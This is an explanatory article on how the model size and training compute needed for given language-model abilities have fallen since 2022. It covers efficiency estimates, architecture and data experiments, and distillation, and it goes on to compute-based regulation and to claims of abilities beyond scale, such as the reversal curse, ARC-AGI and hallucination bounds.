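By 2026, models with a few billion parameters could pass tests that, in Wei and colleagues' 2022 list, had required tens or hundreds of billions. The drop in required training compute was less clear, and new architectures explain only part of either change.

### Two entries from the 2022 list

In that list, GPT-3 was trained with the least compute of any model that beat guessing on MMLU, and LaMDA with the least of any that benefited from chain of thought on mathematical word problems. The table compares them with smaller models from later studies. Guessing would score close to zero on GSM8K's word problems.

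| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Above chance | – |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | – | Chain of thought helps |
| Cheng and colleagues' dense transformer | 4.1 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 48.6% | – |
| Geiping and colleagues' looped model, after 180 billion tokens | 3.5 billion | 3.5 × 10²² | – | 9–10% |
| Ouro, a looped model | 1.4 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 67.4% | 78.9% |

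Ouro passes both tests easily, so the smallest sufficient size is now 1.4 billion parameters or less. In 2022, the smallest models to pass were the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on MMLU and the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA on word problems, so the threshold has fallen about fiftyfold or more on each test.

Ouro used more training compute than either GPT-3 or LaMDA, but it scored far above the threshold, so a version trained with less compute would probably have passed too. The other two small models give better evidence about compute. Cheng and colleagues' transformer passed MMLU with about a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute, and Geiping and colleagues' model began solving word problems with about a quarter of LaMDA's.

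The fiftyfold fall in compute on MMLU is uncertain because the GPT-3 family has a wide gap between its two largest models. The 13-billion-parameter version used 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and did not pass, but the family's real threshold could have been only slightly higher. The compute needed has therefore fallen at least fourfold, but how much more cannot be determined from the data.

Architecture is unlikely to explain most of the MMLU result. GPT-3 and Cheng and colleagues' small model are both transformers and trained on similar amounts of text (300 billion and 262 billion tokens). Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with its original constants, predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 2.17 for the small model. That would make the small model worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which did not pass. Something the law holds fixed must have improved, such as the quality of the text, the training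 method or the details of the design.

The compute figures also cover only each model's own training. If a larger model wrote the worked solutions used in Ouro's later training, Ouro's full total would include that model's training compute and exceed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Estimates of the overall fall

To measure the trend across many models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They extended the scaling law so that the penalties for limited size and limited data shrink each year, even for the same number of parameters and tokens:

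L = (A/N^α)e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β)e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates of improvement. The fit omits the irreducible loss because it could not be estimated reliably from the data. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over 2014–2023, that amounts to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period.

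Next-token loss measures ability only indirectly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The common scale allows comparisons between old and new models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

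Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these results with estimates by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. It also gives its author's best guess, which includes training after pretraining.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2–50 |
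| Scher, 2025 | 16 times | 2–200, around a final guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI author's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |

The 2024 study's range is wider here than in the original because it comes from a later calculation that used updated data. The ranges are so wide that the estimates can barely be told apart. A threshold that falls by a factor of 3 each year falls ninefold in two years, compared with a hundredfold at a factor of 10.

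### Capability per parameter

Another estimate concerns size instead of compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same score) / (the model's actual parameters)

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A model's density is the size of the reference model that would score as well, divided by the model's own size, so a 2-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a twelvefold increase per year. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral about four months after Mistral's release.

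Density can rise without any improvement in design because it doesn't account for how much text a model is trained on. The reference curve assumes one trillion training tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as a 2.5-billion-parameter model with the same architecture trained on one trillion. The smaller model's density would be 2.5, although it used six times as much training compute. Developers did train small models on increasing amounts of text, so the densing law partly measures the use of more training compute to get the same performance from fewer parameters.

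The reference curve is also a long extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with only 5 million to 800 million parameters, and most of these models scored at chance on the benchmarks. They used stronger open models to link loss to scores, and they caution that the growth rate depends on which tests and reference models are used. The trend does not extend to obscure facts, since Li found almost no improvement in how well models of a given size recall them. He attributes the higher density on reasoning tests to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures.

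### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The 2024 estimate concerns next-token loss, the 2025 one concerns benchmark scores, and the densing law concerns parameters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* criticizes a comparison of three other estimates, which have halving times of six to eight months. These estimates don't independently confirm one another, because two concern the cost of training a model and one concerns the cost of running it. The paper argues that the cost of running a model fell mostly because small models learned from larger ones.

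Estimates also depend on the statistical method. A common one is to fix a level of capability and track how much compute successive models use to reach it. This gives absurd results when few models qualify. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that month as a trend implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

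Fitting one formula to all the models avoids this problem but requires stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, which they may, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill argues that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

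Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train specifically for them. None of the estimates fully covers reinforcement learning and other later training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The exact rate of the trend is therefore much less certain than its direction, which is well established. Several methods give the same direction, and newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute.

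### Testing what architecture contributed

A trend across published models can't be used to separate the effect of architecture from that of other changes. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments, training small language models on the same web text with the same tokenizer and changing one component at a time. The components included the position encoding, normalization, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer).

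Most changes cut the compute needed for a given loss by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Adding other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers raises the total to about 76, still hundreds of times smaller than 22,000.

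The researchers then asked whether the gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and older-style transformers at a range of sizes, and fitted the best loss at each level of compute with

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Older-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
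| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

Setting the loss formulas for a transformer and an LSTM equal shows that, to reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows with the transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The measured gain was 7.9 at a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 at a loss 2.5 above it.

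The two kinds of transformer have almost the same exponent, so the components that researchers added after 2017 gave the modern one a roughly constant saving at every scale tested.

### Why high thresholds fall further than low ones

If an ability appears at a given loss, an architecture with a better scaling exponent lowers its compute threshold by a larger factor when that loss is lower. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 15 times as much compute as a transformer for an ability that takes the transformer 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about 90 times as much for one that takes the transformer 10¹⁸ FLOP.

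Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit grows with scale, which is a better division of compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's gives about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The smaller model has a lower predicted loss, and Hoffmann's rule could match the larger model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. Better allocation can therefore greatly reduce the model size at which an ability appears, even without a change in architecture.

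Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better allocation 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

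The largest architectural gain therefore came before the 2022 list. GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM were already transformers, so switching from LSTMs cannot explain why later transformers pass the same tests at a smaller size. The choice of baseline can also make progress appear to continue. Ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over a dense transformer stays constant at about twofold.

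Later architectural changes have brought smaller savings. Olmo Hybrid's fitted scaling law, for example, implies that it needs 43% fewer tokens to reach the same data penalty. A future design could still have a better scaling exponent than the transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that it might look unremarkable, or even worse than the transformer, in small experiments.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

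The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million, so extending their curves to 2023 means extrapolating by several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents changes by 25% while the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed, the total gain moves from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes is more stable than the total.

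The choice of baseline could also affect the result. The LSTMs had one layer, although two-layer versions did worse at the sizes tested. Better-tuned LSTMs could have reduced the transformers' advantage. All models read passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages might have increased that advantage, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs mainly fall behind later in a passage.

Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain for the transformer, with a central value of 7.2 and a range of 3.3 to 45.7. They assumed that switching to a transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Under that assumption, the gain can grow only slightly with scale, and their estimate rises from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the gain grows with scale, but they cannot establish its size in large models.

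### Better and simpler training text

Data may explain more of the recent progress than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. All were transformers, but they differed in optimizer and training settings as well as architecture.

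At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest data and recipe together reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain is much less than the product of the separate gains, which is 44.

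These figures depend on the tests, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText but might have done better on tests of law or programming. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have more spare capacity. They argue that the main benefit of many design changes was to make large training runs possible and stable, a benefit that a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure.

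Simplifying the training text can lower the threshold further. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters on simplified language. On tasks in simplified language, with no solved examples in the prompt, these models did as well as models six times larger trained on ordinary text. The sixfold reduction applies to a narrower ability, because the small models only had to learn simplified language. Still, it suggests that large models use some of their parameters to handle the variety of ordinary language rather than the tested task.

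### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which learned from the transformer BERT and kept 97% of its performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

If BERT's training is included, the first such student takes 103% of the original compute, so distillation saves nothing until the teacher is reused. With ten students sharing the same teacher, the average per student falls to 13% of the original compute. Distillation can thus greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but someone still has to train the first model that has it. Published estimates of progress usually include only the student's compute, so they overstate the fall for a developer without a teacher.

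Distillation does not always produce an unusually capable model for its size. Xiao and colleagues compared some open models with smaller versions made by distillation or pruning, which removes parameters after training. The smaller versions usually had lower density, or capability relative to size, than the originals. A developer can save training compute this way without reaching the smallest size that a given ability requires.

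### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models that write long chains of thought. The model tries to solve problems, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that this training improved early models' performance on science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute would have.

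That estimate combines two effects, because the new training also made the models write much more before answering. Davidson and colleagues' figure for chain of thought alone was already over 9 on many tests. The two figures come from different models and tests, so dividing one by the other would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A measure of the total computation behind a model's use would need to include both training and answering.

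Reinforcement learning may itself require a minimum scale, because a model that never produces a correct solution has no successful attempts to learn from. Epoch AI suggests that such training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became very valuable for larger ones. If so, it lowers the threshold for difficult problems only in models that can already solve some of them.

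### Whether small experiments can pick the best design

Testing every proposed architecture at full scale would cost too much, so researchers compare designs in small models. These comparisons can be misleading. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the Evolved Transformer outperformed the plain transformer only at small sizes.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the problem to poor tuning. A design can look bad because researchers chose the wrong training settings, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to transformers with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, they found no reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

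Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one good combination, researchers would need to try about 37 at the smaller size and 10 at the larger one. Fitting a scaling law requires good settings at every size it includes, tuned more precisely than in this example, which helps explain why so many more trials were necessary.

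The researchers then used the method to test whether a transformer should normalize its numbers before or after each part of a layer, a question that had taken the field years to settle. In their small models, normalizing first worked better as size increased, which agrees with what developers had learned from larger models. This is encouraging, but the answer was already known, and the largest model in the study was far smaller than most useful language models.

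Lourie and colleagues' findings also bear on the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, in which Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and kept most other settings fixed. The findings suggest that this kind of search can miss the best loss in very small models. If the search fell further short of the best loss for one design than for the other, the measured exponents would be wrong, and extrapolation would magnify the error.

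Small experiments are therefore better at showing which design improves faster than at predicting exact losses, and even showing that requires thorough tuning at several sizes. Small experiments also can't reveal an advantage that appears only with long inputs or in abilities that small models lack. Lourie and colleagues use loss to predict capability, which works for many ordinary comparisons but can hide large differences in recall and reasoning.

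### Rules that use training compute as a trigger

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

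Falling thresholds weaken the link between such a figure and any particular ability. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, a model could have it with this much compute:

| Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ |

All of these are well below the European line. Longer reasoning at answering time widens the gap, because it can improve a model without more training compute. Developers also keep using more compute for their largest models, so a growing number of models above a fixed line are no longer among the most capable.

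The case for using compute anyway is mainly practical. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can test abilities only once a model exists. It is also a single number that is easy to calculate. The European rule treats it as a first filter. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods improve.

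Lowering the threshold only partly solves the problem. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, the Commission would have to cut the threshold about tenfold every two years to keep covering models with that ability. Each cut would bring in more developers, most of whose models might be harmless. Designating individual models avoids this, but regulators first have to notice that a small model has the ability.

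Scale-dependent progress gives defenders a stronger argument. If the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, the developers with the most compute will tend to benefit most from new methods. Compute would then remain a good guide to who is likely to develop a new ability first, even as older abilities come to require less compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this pattern moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute.

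The argument is weaker for abilities that spread through better data or distillation. A small developer can train a model on a public text collection or a larger model's answers without a large training run. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but they do not mention the compute used to train the model that generated it. A student model could therefore stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP even if its teacher was far above it. A compute trigger can give early warning of a danger that exists only in the newest models, but if smaller developers can soon reproduce that danger, regulators also need to test what their models can do.

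## Capabilities said to be beyond scale, and what became of the claims

Regulating models by their training compute makes sense only if more compute tends to bring more abilities. Some researchers have argued that scaling up language models will never produce certain abilities. The evidence that could disprove such a claim depends on the reasons given for it.

| Ground for "never" | Example | What could overturn the claim |
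|---|---|---|
| A proof under stated assumptions | A transformer of fixed depth can't follow five swapped cups through sequences of any length | Dropping an assumption, for instance by letting the model write out steps |
| Missing information | A model can't know a birthday that its training text never mentions | Supplying the information |
| The training objective | A model that learns to predict the next word can't recall a fact in reverse | Changing the objective or the order of the text |
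| Repeated failure so far | GPT-3 and several later models failed at Word in Context | One model that succeeds |

Repeated failure is the weakest ground for claiming that a capability is beyond scale. A larger transformer eventually passed Word in Context after earlier ones had failed. Many well-known claims rest on several grounds, so a new result may refute one part of a claim without refuting the rest.

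### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can do the same. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent people with unique descriptions, such as the composer of a piece called "Abyssal Melodies". They trained GPT-3 models further on 30 facts stated with the name first and 30 stated with the description first, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the models had a chance to learn that such statements are reversible.

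The 175-billion-parameter model answered new questions about the facts as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Exact-match scoring could have hidden gradual progress, so the researchers also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the right name and to a random one. They found no detectable difference at any size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Using 40,000 training examples instead of 3,000 didn't help either. In another experiment, Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters learned instructions for answering particular questions. They got over 80% right when the question came first in the instruction and less than 7% when the answer did.

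The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic. The problem was how training had stored the fact.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second set of questions covered only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so the gap on those pairs is wider, at 100% against 33%. GPT-4's later training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed a gap in the same direction.

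A simple explanation for the reversal curse is that models are trained to predict the next word. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but nothing directly rewards it for predicting A after B. In a toy model that consists of a table with one adjustable number for each ordered pair of words, training raises the number for A followed by B. The number for B followed by A stays at zero, so A scores no higher after B than any other name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer trained only on facts in one order. Adding parameters to the toy model would enlarge its table, but training would still not raise the number for B followed by A.

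More training text doesn't reliably fix the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. A rare fact may never appear in the other order.

Their solution was to train on every passage twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The resulting models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same compute. The reversal curse is therefore not an architectural limit of transformers.

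A different training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a transformer that learned to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A new method that further trained Llama to predict hidden words from the text on both sides raised its score by about 70 points.

Diffusion language models take this idea further. During training they see text with randomly chosen words hidden and predict those words from everything still visible. To write, they start with hidden words and fill them in over several steps. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from 2025, beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a Chinese poem, getting over 40% right compared with GPT-4o's 34%. LLaDA's scores for previous and next lines were also much closer together than GPT-4o's, but mainly because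 it got only about half of the next lines right, compared with about 83% for GPT-4o.

*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse. One possible reason is that filling the gap in "___ composed this piece" is not quite the same task as completing "The composer of this piece is ___". *DiffER* reduced the problem by changing how training handles names and by balancing the two orders in the data. The evidence so far favors changing the data or the objective, and switching architectures helps mainly when it also changes the objective.

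### Novel puzzles

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data. He therefore designed ARC-AGI to measure how efficiently a system learns. By this argument, a larger language model stores more patterns and can handle a wider range of familiar problems, but has no better way of adapting to an unfamiliar one.

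For several years the scores supported his claim. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and the much more capable GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, the benchmark's organizers reported 76% for OpenAI's o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. With 172 times as much computation per task, it scored 88%. OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's public tasks in the training data, which probably helped, but the hidden test tasks were new to the model.

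The extra computation added 12 points. The earlier jump from 5% to 76% came with both reasoning training and longer answers, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize (2025) ranks such reasoning systems with the invention of language models. It credits much of the progress in 2025 to refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves a draft answer.

By November 2026, general models had almost completed the first two versions of the benchmark. ARC Prize lists these scores, among others:

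| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

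Computation explains part of the progress. In the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' hardware, the best entry scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the gap between systems with and without such limits at 30 to 60 percentage points. It concludes that progress reflects spending on computation as much as better architecture, and suggests that large amounts of synthetic training data may also have helped.

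### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score that depends on how many actions a model takes to complete each level, compared with a human:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions makes progress look abrupt. If a model goes from using four times as many actions as a human to using 1.25 times as many, its score rises from 6% to 64%. A model can therefore score low because it takes many actions to complete levels or because it can't complete them at all.

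The scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

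| Model | ARC Prize's standard test | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first three standard scores come from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which also noted that the trend pointed to near-perfect scores by the end of the year. The November scores of up to 100% may come from either harness, so they don't necessarily continue the standard column.

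The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 38.3% came from OpenAI's own software with two settings turned on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain, which implies a starting score of about 13%. OpenAI's runs therefore probably differed from the official test in other ways. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings open to all users but rejected harnesses built around the benchmark. Such a harness can encode a solution to one game. The Decoder describes a harness that scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

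ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest evidence about computation at answering time, because it compares one model under different conditions. In the Standard harness, increasing the reasoning effort from medium to the maximum raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. Keeping the reasoning between moves, as the Provider Adapter harness does, helped even more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in that harness with its reasoning effort set to "none".

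The model's parameters were the same in all of these comparisons. A researcher who had seen only the lower scores might have blamed the model's size or architecture for a failure that better working memory could fix. But even with reasoning effort at "none", Astra keeps whatever it learned in reasoning training, so the comparisons don't show what pretraining alone can do.

The effect of size is much harder to estimate. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Haiku 5.5, which their developers sell as smaller models, did well on ARC-AGI-1 but scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Size, the harness, the reasoning training and the amount of computation may all matter for ARC-AGI-3's games. Measuring the effect of size would require models of several sizes with the same training and harness.

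Some of the gain may also come from practice on similar games, since Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training plausible. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

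The results refute the prediction that language models would keep failing ARC-AGI. Every top model also has reasoning training, so the results are compatible with Chollet's narrower point that larger pretrained models alone would make little progress. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't imply equal progress on other tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index of programming tasks, and that users complained that it repeated steps in long tasks.

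### False statements

Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower limit on how often this happens with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from other facts. The limit doesn't depend on the architecture or the quality of the data.

The proof uses a method that Alan Turing developed for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people who come up only once. A mention removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one for that person, in which case the other 999 contain nothing about that birthday. A new question drawn from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed mention, so about 20% of such questions will concern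 people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

If the model answers these questions anyway, it can only guess, and a guess among 365 days is almost always wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, states the result in terms of the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − corrections

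The corrections are small when there are many possible answers, plenty of training data and a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things are true. In the birthday example, the model would make false statements about 20% of the time or more.

Adding parameters doesn't change the singleton rate, and adding text lowers it only if the new text repeats known facts more than it introduces new ones. This bound concerns facts missing from the training text, whereas the storage limit concerns facts the model has seen but lacks room for. Kalai and Vempala found no similar statistical reason for false statements about facts that usually appear more than once, such as book titles, or about systematic facts, such as sums. A better model could avoid those mistakes.

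A model can also avoid the bound by declining to answer. A program that looks up known birthdays and otherwise answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement about them, although it has learned nothing new. The bound doesn't apply because the program's answers no longer resemble the training text, in which people mostly mention a birthday when they know it. Pretraining rewards closely matching that text, so abstaining usually has to come from later training or instructions.

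Common tests discourage abstaining because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues recommend giving one point for a right answer and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, where t is a stated confidence level. If a model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's probability of being right is above 75%.

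In a 50-question test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave no false answers when instructed to abstain if they lacked evidence, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave false answers 6% of the time. The test was very small and the models are older, but the results show that a simple instruction can reduce false answers without retraining.

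Newer models still fall far short of perfect factual recall. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best score on a test of factual recall and hallucination was 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Under the test's original rules, a wrong answer cancels out a right one and an abstention counts as zero. A score of 54 could mean 54% right and the rest unanswered, or 77% right and 23% wrong.

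### Learning after deployment

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to how language models learn. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent agent learns from the consequences of its own actions throughout its life. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation win in the long run, so he does not oppose scale itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Sutton, proposes agents that learn mainly from continuous interaction with their surroundings.

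Part of this objection follows from a counting argument. A model whose parameters no longer change can keep new information only in its input. An input of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes, however many parameters the model has. An external store of notes removes this limit, but the model then has to find the right note when it needs one.

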